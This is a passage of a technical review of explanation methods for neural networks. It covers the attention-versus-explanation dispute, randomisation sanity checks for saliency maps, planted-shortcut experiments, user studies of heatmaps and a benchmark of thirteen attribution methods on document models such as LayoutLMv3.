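$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two predictions, the second is the difference between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training pushes the weights apart. On all four remaining tasks, training this way produced networks that were about as accurate as the original but had clearly different weights, with average divergences between 0.41 and 0.51. Jain and Wallace's separate searches had found much larger differences in weights for the same change in output, so alternative weights do exist but are less extreme than the first paper suggested.

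The last test uses attention weights from one network to guide another. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that processes each word separately from its neighbours, and gave it fixed weights for averaging the results. The table shows this second network's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

| Origin of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
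| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights must therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, so it is hard to call them arbitrary.

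The bottom row is harder to interpret. On IMDb reviews, the network trained to differ had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original, yet its weights gave the simple network a worse score than equal weights did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such weights are not an equally good explanation. But an LSTM can store the sentiment of a whole review in the vector at "was", and a large weight on that vector would then describe the LSTM's computation correctly. The simple network gets only the word "was", so the same weight would hurt its prediction. The test measures whether the weights fall on words that are informative by themselves, not whether they are faithful to the network that produced them.

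### One explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation. If either the word "Proof" or the closing square is enough for the label, a picture that highlights the word is not wrong merely because the square would have given the same label, since the model may still have used the word. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection and replied that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations.

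The point is correct, but it applies only when the text repeats its evidence. It doesn't explain the film review in which the alternative weights highlighted "was", because that word isn't a second, sufficient reason to call the review negative. More likely, the vector at "was" contained information from the rest of the review. If so, the vector at "waste" probably did too, and the original picture is also a poor guide to which words mattered.

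Naim and Asher offer a different defence, based on corrected weights that leave out the part of the attention that cannot affect a head's output. They repeated the search for alternatives and found that when the predictions stayed close, the original and alternative corrected weights were also close. This is roughly what one would expect from their mathematics. The defence helps only authors who draw the corrected weights, which the usual attention picture does not show.

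After the exchange, the finding of weak correlations in recurrent networks still holds, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call those experiments convincing. The finding that different weights can give the same predictions also holds, but in a milder form and only for some tasks. *Attention is not Explanation* does not hold as a general statement. Wiegreffe and Pinter still warn researchers against using attention to find one true account of how a model connects its input to its output.

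### Using a method designed for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova thought that the dispute had missed an obvious question. Most people who publish attention weights want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and other methods exist for exactly that. One of them multiplies each word's input vector $x_i$ by the gradient of the score $f_c$ for class $c$:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c \cdot x_i$$

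A word's gradient score reflects the whole path from the word to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could have used the gradients in the first place.

Saving computation is the usual reason for using attention, since the model computes the weights anyway, but it is a weak reason for a classifier. Multiplying input by gradient takes only one backward pass and a line of code. Occlusion takes more computation, since a page of 512 tokens needs 513 forward passes if one covers a single token at a time. That is still manageable with a small model like LayoutLMv3 for someone preparing a figure for a paper, who has only a few pages to explain.

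Computing requirements matter more for large generative models. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that gradient methods can need substantial computing power when a model has billions of parameters. A written answer also has many tokens, and each may need its own explanation.

Two recent methods learn how to combine attention weights instead of using them as they are. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) removes parts of the input for a set of examples, measures the effects, and learns how much each attention head's weights should count towards predicting them. The result is about as accurate as methods that remove many parts of every new input, and it takes much less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does something similar for a model that reasons about images,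 using 1,152 attention values for each pair of image region and piece of text. It learns only from examples that the model answered correctly, so it may work less well on wrong answers, which are often the ones an auditor needs to understand.

Both methods support Bastings and Filippova's argument more than they support the ordinary attention picture. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that averaging the heads is unreliable, and they use the removals to determine which heads to rely on.

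Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any one alternative, and they acknowledge that the alternatives have faults. For example, deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. They also accept attention for other purposes, such as studying what individual heads do. Their argument gives a reason to try other methods first, but it does not show that those methods are more faithful for a given document model.

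### From one attention layer to many heads

Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention, and Jain and Wallace limited their firmest conclusions to recurrent networks. One of their results, that equal weights do little harm, probably does not carry over to transformers. Equal weights do so little harm in an LSTM because it has already moved information between words before the attention layer. In a transformer, self-attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. With equal weights in every head, each token would receive the same average of the whole page, and a document model probably would not work well. Bastings and Filippova offer some support for this, noting that a machine translation system gets much worse with equal weights, whereas even random weights barely affect text classification.

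Any single weight probably matters less in a transformer. If someone removes the attention weight from [CLS] to "Proof" in one head of the last layer, the base version of LayoutLMv3 still has 143 other heads, and information from the word may have reached [CLS] in an earlier layer or through the vectors of neighbouring words. An unchanged label would therefore be even weaker evidence about the word than it was for Serrano and Smith. Shuffling the weights in every head at once would avoid that problem, but it would probably break the model, and the result would be little use for judging any particular picture.

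*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the experiments to generative transformers, including GPT-2 and two Llama models. It first confirms that the intervention moved the attention, by 16% to 24% of the total, and then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could simply mean that the weights had hardly changed.

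Other researchers have tested rankings instead of changing weights. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) ran deletion tests on models including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama-2, and its own method, based on internal activations, did better than raw attention and attention rollout. This is moderate evidence, because inventors of a method usually report tests in which it does well, but it suggests that raw attention is a weak ranking in transformers as well as in LSTMs. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), such doubts about attention pictures were one reason researchers began to switch off whole heads.

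### A defence from statute prediction

In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) are aware of the dispute and defend attention with their own test. Their model predicts which laws apply to a court case from its description. It turns each sentence into a vector with a pretrained language model, and each law has three attention heads that weight the sentences. The explanation consists of each head's highest-weighted sentence, so it has at most three sentences. For a law against theft from a dwelling, all three heads gave the most weight to the same sentence, in which the accused opens a locked box and takes gold and silver jewels.

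Pawar and colleagues removed these sentences and checked whether the model still predicted the law. Then they kept only these sentences and checked again.

| Collection | Average sentences per case | Predictions lost without the top sentences | Predictions kept with only the top sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 laws | 57 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 72 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

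This looks like good evidence for the Indian cases, where removing three sentences, about a twentieth of an average case, changed more than two fifths of the predictions. For the European cases, the top sentences were usually sufficient for the prediction but rarely necessary. Pawar and colleagues think that long case descriptions are repetitive. When a text is repetitive, a picture can show one explanation among several.

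Unlike Serrano and Smith's test, this one has no comparison with removing or keeping sentences chosen at random. This matters most for the 90.2%. With only ten articles to choose from, a model might predict a common article from almost any three sentences of a case, in which case we could learn little about the attention weights from the figure. A random baseline would be easy to add, and I expect attention to beat it, though I'm not sure by how much.

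The model's design also favours attention. The language model processes each sentence separately, so no sentence's vector contains information from another, and a single attention layer then combines the vectors. Removing a sentence from the case therefore has the same effect as setting its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. The design resembles the networks without an encoder in which Serrano and Smith found that attention ranked inputs by importance fairly well. LayoutLMv3 mixes information between tokens in twelve layers, so the result does not transfer to it. Someone who wants informative attention pictures from a document model could still borrow the design, for example by encoding each paragraph separately and using attention only to combine the paragraphs.

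### What changing the weights can establish

If changing the attention weights leaves the label the same, the label did not depend on those exact weights. The experiments show that this is common in recurrent text classifiers, and that even the largest weight often does not determine the label. The inference that a label depends on a word because the word has a large weight therefore often fails.

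The same experiments cannot show whether the label depends on the word itself, because they change how the model combines its internal vectors and leave the word on the page. Information about the word also stays in the vectors of its neighbours. Testing a claim about the word "Proof" requires changing that word on the page.

These experiments also cannot show that attention is never informative. Each result holds for particular networks and tasks, and there are substantial exceptions: the positive diabetes cases, the networks without mixing and the Indian court cases, though the last result lacks a baseline. The benchmark of Saifullah and colleagues gives more direct evidence in favour of attention in document models, since raw attention ranked among the more faithful methods.

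## Heatmaps tested on randomised models, planted shortcuts and human readers

Heatmaps are hard to mark right or wrong because nobody knows in advance what a correct heatmap of a trained model looks like. Some researchers have therefore designed tests where they know at least part of the answer. They have erased what a model learned and checked whether its heatmap changed, or trained a model on a shortcut they planted and checked whether the heatmap showed it. Others have shown heatmaps to people and measured how well those people could then predict the model's answers.

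### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues started from the idea that an explanation of a model must depend on the model. They replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heatmaps after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a CNN trained on photographs. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of those images. Such a network has only memorised its labels and does no better than guessing on new images.

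Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which score each pixel by how fast the class score would change with it. Guided Backpropagation, which also computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. Its maps did not change however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail, also failed. This counts against using it to sharpen the coarse cells of a page heatmap.

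Two other methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one. With both methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the signed scores and those in the original map fell to zero almost at once.

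Adebayo and colleagues explain the surviving outlines with a very small network. It slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 numbers over a picture $x$, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU lets the signal through and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge they differ, and the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter is. An edge detector, which involves no model at all, can produce very similar pictures.

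This is a particular danger with documents, where almost every edge belongs to a letter, a line or a stamp. An untrained network could easily produce a sensible-looking map that covers the print and leaves the margins blank. Gradient times input has a further problem on the inverted paragraph pictures of Mishra and colleagues. If black is encoded as zero, every pixel in the black background scores zero under any model, so only the letters can be coloured.

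Passing the randomisation test is necessary but not sufficient. A picture that stays the same when the model has learned nothing cannot show what the model learned. But a program that seeds a random number generator with a network's weights and colours the page with the output would produce a useless picture and still pass, because the picture changes completely whenever the weights change. A more realistic example is Grad-CAM's averaging step, which can give the strongest colour to a region that counts against the label. A heatmap with that error would still change if someone randomised the network.

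### The dispute over the test

Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they doubt that the randomisation test measures this well. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) blame the choice of images. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains a single digit. A correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may highlight it too because there is nothing else to highlight. The maps could therefore look alike because of the task rather than the method.

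To separate the two, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map had to differ from that of an untrained network. They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of five classes. In their examples, the untrained network's maps highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. This held for plain gradients and for Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test. They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate the existing methods. Their evidence is mostly example maps, and they did not test Grad-CAM.

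This matters for heatmaps of single paragraphs, because an image of a paragraph, like an MNIST image, contains only characters on an empty background. A full page with a letterhead, a table and a signature would be a harder test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test gave different results from occlusion. Using 1,000 photographs and three CNNs, they replaced the regions each method ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how much the model's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this measure. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their explanation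 for the differing results can be checked independently.

Part of it concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures that researchers use to compare heatmaps before and after randomisation. In each small patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, it multiplies two numbers. One compares the average values of the maps, and the other compares their patterns:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

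where cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a small constant. Suppose both maps have a variance of 0.04 and $c$ is 0.0009. If the maps are identical, $s$ is 1. If they are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and $s$ is about 0.01, which counts as an excellent result in the randomisation test. Noisy methods such as plain gradients therefore get good scores partly because they are noisy.

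Grad-CAM passed the 2018 test, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were clustered at the top with those of the two methods that failed, so by this measure its maps hardly changed. The SSIM formula may explain this. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large blank areas. Where a patch is equally blank in both maps, both numbers in the formula are 1, and enough of these patches will raise the average however much the coloured part has moved. If so, the pass was justified, but it depended on the researchers' judgement of the pictures and their choice of measure.

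Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the output backwards, because the early layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Suppose a layer has equally many strong and weak activations, and each strong one is at least ten times as large as any weak one. If random weights then combine them, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the strong group, according to the paper's formula. Regions with strong activations therefore still dominate the output, and a faithful map should still show them. Networks with residual paths, such as ResNets, change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a method at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

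Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so that noisy methods lose their advantage. Gradient methods then scored worse, though the largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. A second version drops the comparison of pictures. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of a heatmap's values and computes

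$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map after complete randomisation. A faithful map should lose its structure, so the result should be positive. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and data. No method was consistently best, and none came close to the entropy of a purely random map.

Recent papers only partly account for this criticism. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 procedure to a new kind of vision transformer, randomising from the deepest layers and comparing maps by absolute rank correlation, which discards the signs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. There, maps from a version of LRP before and after randomising a network's last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. By the 2018 standard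 this would count against the method, but Binder and colleagues would reply that a large part of the network was still intact.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) gives some evidence that a heatmap can depend on the model's weights without accurately marking the relevant parts of an image. Cedro and Chlebus applied five methods, including Grad-CAM, to 11 image models and compared the heatmaps with regions that people had marked as relevant, such as the infected part of a lung. Pretraining made the heatmaps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently bring them closer to the marked regions. The Grad-CAM results on vision transformers need some care because those maps came from the last block, just before its feed-forward network, where the patch vectors can usually no longer affect the score.

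Some models classified well even though almost none of the heatmap fell inside the region a doctor had marked. The model may have learned a shortcut outside that region, or the heatmap may have been wrong. The doctor's marking shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the model uses.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by deciding what the model will learn. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture, and they ask whether she could find this out from the explanations.

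To test this, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding a signal to every training image of one class. In a task of estimating age from hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on every image in the pre-puberty class. For other models, the signal was vertical stripes or a blurred background. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. To confirm that each model used its shortcut, they added the signal to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the planted class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time.

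Adebayo and colleagues tested four heatmap methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. They did not test Grad-CAM or attention weights. The table gives the SSIM between the heatmaps and an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. In each case the image contains the signal, and the ranges cover the four methods. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and those above 0.75 as high.

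| Task and planted signal | Model relies on the signal | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays, tag | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds, tag | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, blur | 0.13–0.21 | – |
| Knee X-rays, blur | 0.13–0.31 | – |
| Dog breeds, blur | 0.29–0.35 | – |

When the shortcut was a visible tag and the image contained it, the heatmaps usually showed it. This success agrees with earlier reports of heatmaps exposing shortcuts. In 2016, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues used the method LIME to show that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them.

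The right-hand column is more troubling because the clean models' heatmaps highlighted the tag nearly as much, even though those models did not rely on it. On dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.76 for the clean model and 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag. An auditor could not tell from a bright tag in either heatmap which model relied on it. The gap may be larger than these numbers suggest, because the ideal map is blank except for the tag, and being blank in the same places raises any map's SSIM score. Even so, a heatmap that highlights a stamp does not prove that the model relies on it.

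All four methods failed on the blurred background, which covers a large area and has no outline to highlight. This result is somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix reports scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for hand X-rays under a differently named measure that also seems to compare heatmaps with the true signal. But Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, finding heatmap methods ineffective for shortcuts that people cannot see.

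The researchers also compared the two models' heatmaps on ordinary images without the signal, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the shortcut. The heatmaps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. The researchers still concluded that the methods would not alert anyone to the shortcut. That seems right, because an auditor normally has one model and no clean copy to compare it with. Heatmaps from two clean models trained separately might also differ, and a changed heatmap of a knee wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the image.

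*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. The low similarities above are compatible with such a result. If explanations of a faulty model differ systematically from those of a clean one, a statistical test could detect the difference, but someone using the faulty model would still have to work out what it meant.

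We can only guess how Grad-CAM would do in these experiments. It would probably find a compact tag, because one or two cells of the last feature map would cover it. It might be better than the other methods at highlighting a blurred background, since it works with whole regions. But the heatmap would show only that the background mattered, and the reader would still have to work out that the blur was the reason.

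### What a clean heatmap is worth to an auditor

Many shortcuts in documents cover the whole page, like the blur, rather than one spot, like the tag. For example, one supplier's invoices may all come from the same scanner and share a slight grey tint or a particular resolution. A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence, so it doesn't help a reader notice such a cue.

Even a shortcut that heatmaps reveal is easy to miss. The model in the insurance example flags fraudulent claims by one branch office's stamp. Suppose the stamp appears on 2% of pages and the heatmap always highlights it. An auditor who looks at 30 random pages has a 55% chance of seeing no stamp. If she began with a 20% suspicion that the model relies on such a mark, 30 clean heatmaps should lower it only to 12%. Real heatmaps sometimes miss the mark, so the drop should be smaller.

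Adebayo and colleagues advise an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular signal to collect inputs containing it and compute the heatmap for the class it might favour. A heatmap for the label "ordinary claim" on a stamped page might show nothing wrong. The method is therefore useful for confirming a suspicion, but the auditor has to think of the stamp first. She can then also test the suspicion more directly, without a heatmap, by adding the stamp to unstamped pages and counting how many labels change. The researchers did this to find out which of their models were faulty.

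All of this assumes that the model's developer is honest, because a model can be trained so that such pictures mislead.

### Heatmaps in the hands of people

A heatmap might help someone spot a model's mistakes even if it fails every strict test, and passing them all doesn't guarantee that it will help anyone. Sun uses the term "utility" for how far an explanation helps people reach their goal, and treats it as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

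The planted-shortcut paper includes a study of how useful explanations are to people, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They saw a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study covered TCAV, which scores how sensitive a class is to a concept the user chooses, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

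| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps were not effective, though in their table, heatmaps do seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model. Without a warning, its median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heatmaps, while the clean model's median stayed at 4. But a rating of 3 is neutral, which falls short of rejecting the model.

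Akula and Zhu (2022) reach a harsher verdict in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. The title is misleading for readers who think of transformers, because the study does not examine attention weights. Akula and Zhu use "attention based" for heatmaps in general, and they tested Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad on VGG-16, a CNN that had to identify bird species from photographs.

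The researchers recruited 180 people from a university's psychology pool, none with a background in computer vision, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Five groups saw heatmaps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the model's predictions. Participants first got to know the model, then judged which images it would classify correctly. This is a good measure of trust because participants score better if they distrust the model when it is about to fail.

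The heatmap groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations, but the groups with TCAV or counterfactual explanations did. Counterfactual explanations show what would have to change in the image for a different answer. In another task, participants compared three networks of known quality, and heatmaps again did not help them recognise the best one. Participants did not like the heatmaps much either. On a scale from 0 to 9, Grad-CAM scored 1.7 for usefulness, compared with 7.4 for TCAV.

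The 180 participants were split into nine groups of about 20. A standard comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The study therefore rules out a dramatic benefit from heatmaps but could easily have missed a moderate one. Akula and Zhu report that the differences in trust were not significant, but they do not give the scores in the text. They also assume, citing earlier work, that heatmaps are faithful in image classification, and did not check this for their own network. If the maps were unfaithful, we should not expect them to help people. Bird species are also hard for non-experts to identify. Highlighting a wing helps little if the viewer doesn't know which wings belong to which species, whereas an insurance clerk knows what a claim form should look like.

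Adebayo and colleagues summarise several other user studies. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP heatmaps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output for new images. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images, which are easy to find and don't depend on any theory of what the model is doing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people struggled to spot the mistakes of a simple model of house prices when they could see exactly how it weighted each feature. So a faithful explanation may not be enough to help people catch errors.

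Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that even a perfect faithfulness score would not be enough, because people judge heatmaps by eye and somebody has to check that their conclusions help with the task at hand. The result of Alqaraawi and colleagues illustrates this. Someone may learn from heatmaps that a document model responds to stamps and signatures, and still not know what it will do with a page that has a stamp but no signature.

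## Benchmarks of explanation methods on document models

The heatmap tests on photographs and X-rays do not show how well the same methods work on a model that combines words, positions and a page image. To test this, Saifullah and colleagues built *DocXEval*, a benchmark that compares 13 explanation methods on trained document models.

### Thirteen methods on four models

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, LiLT and LayoutLMv3 on eight collections of documents. Three are for sorting pages by type, and four are for labeling the words on forms and receipts. The last, DocVQA, contains questions about pages, which the models answer by marking where the answer starts and ends. They explained the models' outputs on 50 to 1,000 test pages from each collection.

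| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Plain gradients, input times gradient, Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP |
| Removal | Occlusion, feature ablation, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Attention | Raw attention, attention rollout |

Feature ablation removes one feature at a time. Occlusion slides a window across the input, 8 tokens wide for words and 16 pixels wide for the image, moving it by half its width at each step. LIME and KernelSHAP remove many random sets of features and fit a simple model to the results. The methods with SHAP in their names estimate Shapley values, which measure a feature's average effect across all combinations of the other features.

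To compare the methods fairly, the researchers converted all scores to the same set of features. Each word has one score for its text, one for its place in the reading order and one for its box on the page. The image has one score for each of its 196 patches. For LayoutLMv3, a 200-word page therefore has 796 features. Occlusion can test a word's text and box separately, for example by removing the text of "Total" and leaving its box in place, whereas an attention weight cannot separate the two.

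### Choosing what to put in a feature's place

A network needs some input, so removing a feature means replacing it with something uninformative. Saifullah and colleagues tested replacements including the markers that language models use for hidden words and for padding, a vector of zeros, an average image and a random image. They replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features, tried every combination of replacements, and measured how much accuracy fell. For each kind of input, they kept the replacement that reduced accuracy the least. For LayoutLMv3, these were the hidden-word marker for text, zeros for positions and the average image for patches.

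They reason that every candidate removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the strangeness of the altered page. This is sensible, but a small drop can also mean that the model has recovered what was missing. A model pretrained to predict hidden words may well guess "Total" from the column of amounts above it. A deletion test would then underestimate the word's importance. This problem affects all 13 methods, so it should distort their ranking less than it distorts the size of the effects.

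### How a deletion test becomes a score

The main deletion test removes features in order of their scores, a small batch at a time. If $f$ is the probability of the model's original answer and $x^{(k)}$ is the page after $k$ steps, the result is the average drop over all $L$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose a page has three batches of features, and the model initially assigns "invoice" a probability of 0.90.

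| Order of removal | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.300 |
| Lowest scores first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.205 |

All three orders end at the same empty page, so only the path differs. For the ranking, Saifullah and colleagues subtract the random result from the top row, which gives 0.125 here. A related measure subtracts the bottom row instead and gives 0.22.

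Seven other measures of faithfulness bring the total to nine. One starts with an empty page and adds the highest-scoring features first. Others remove random sets of features and check whether the scores predict the change in output. Two of the nine were useless here. Monotonicity is 1 if the output rises at every step as features are added back and 0 otherwise, and it was nearly always 0. Infidelity was almost the same for most methods.

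The remaining eight of the 17 measures concern other qualities. Explanations do better on complexity measures when they concentrate on few features, and on robustness measures when slight noise in the input changes them little. Two more measures check formal properties, such as whether an explanation's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real page and its output for an empty one.

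### How raw attention was scored and where it ranked

For raw attention, the researchers used the attention weight on each token as that token's score. They don't state which layer or heads the weights came from, or which token was attending, so anyone relying on the result needs to check the published code. For LayoutLMv3, raw attention has scores only for text and image, and the paper doesn't explain how the deletion tests handled layout and reading order, which have no scores.

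To combine the results, Saifullah and colleagues ranked the methods for each of the 32 pairs of model and collection, then averaged the ranks.

| Criterion | The four best-ranked methods |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, integrated gradients |
| Robustness | Attention rollout, raw attention, integrated gradients, occlusion |
| Complexity | LIME, raw attention, occlusion, feature ablation |
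| Formal properties | LIME, integrated gradients, raw attention, occlusion |

Raw attention and occlusion were the only methods to rank in the top four on every criterion. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, input times gradient and DeepLIFT ranked at the bottom on most measures. After looking at sample explanations as well, the researchers chose occlusion as the most reliable method overall. They found that integrated gradients often spread importance over the whole page, which made its pictures hard to read.

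The order within the leading group is weak evidence of which method is best, because many differences between methods were not statistically significant, even where the average ranks looked far apart. The question-answering task had only four pairs of model and collection, too few to test any two methods against each other. The results support saying that raw attention was among the better methods, but not that it beats feature ablation.

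### Three good methods disagree about text and image

An auditor may want to know whether a document model relies on the words or on the look of the page. Saifullah and colleagues took the top tenth of the features in each explanation and counted how many belonged to each kind of input. The table gives some of their results for LayoutLMv3.

| Collection and method | Text | Reading order | Layout | Image |
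|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP page types, occlusion | 19% | 9% | 13% | 59% |
| RVL-CDIP page types, integrated gradients | 55% | 7% | 21% | 18% |
| RVL-CDIP page types, raw attention | 17% | – | – | 83% |
| CORD receipts, occlusion | 31% | 38% | 31% | 0% |
| CORD receipts, integrated gradients | 37% | 31% | 32% | 0% |
| CORD receipts, raw attention | 68% | – | – | 32% |
| DocVQA questions, occlusion | 61% | 20% | 16% | 3% |
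| DocVQA questions, integrated gradients | 57% | 20% | 23% | 0% |
| DocVQA questions, raw attention | 72% | – | – | 28% |

On RVL-CDIP, raw attention suggests that the model relies mostly on visual input, while integrated gradients suggests that it relies mostly on text. Both methods rank in the top four for faithfulness, so a high rank evidently doesn't make a method trustworthy for determining which input the model relies on more.

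Part of the disagreement comes from how the features are counted. On a page of 200 words, the 196 image patches make up a quarter of the features that occlusion can score. Raw attention has no separate scores for reading order and layout, so the patches make up half of its features. Even if the scores were random, the image's share would therefore be twice as large under raw attention as under occlusion.

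The receipts show a related effect. Those in a timing test averaged 26 words, so raw attention has 26 text features and 196 patches to choose from. Its top tenth has about 22 places, and a receipt may have too few relevant words to fill them. Occlusion can choose from 78 features that belong to words. On the FUNSD forms, which averaged 179 words in the same test, raw attention gives the image only 2%. This explanation doesn't work for DocVQA, where pages usually have plenty of words. On two sample DocVQA pages, raw attention highlighted patches at the top of the page. These could be attention sinks, but nobody has tested this.

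The models' accuracy on the receipts gives a rough check on how much the image matters. RoBERTa scores 96.3 with words and reading order alone, and LayoutLMv3 scores 97.0. The image can't be adding much, which fits the zeros from occlusion and integrated gradients. This check doesn't work for RVL-CDIP, because either the words or the look of a page is nearly enough to classify it.

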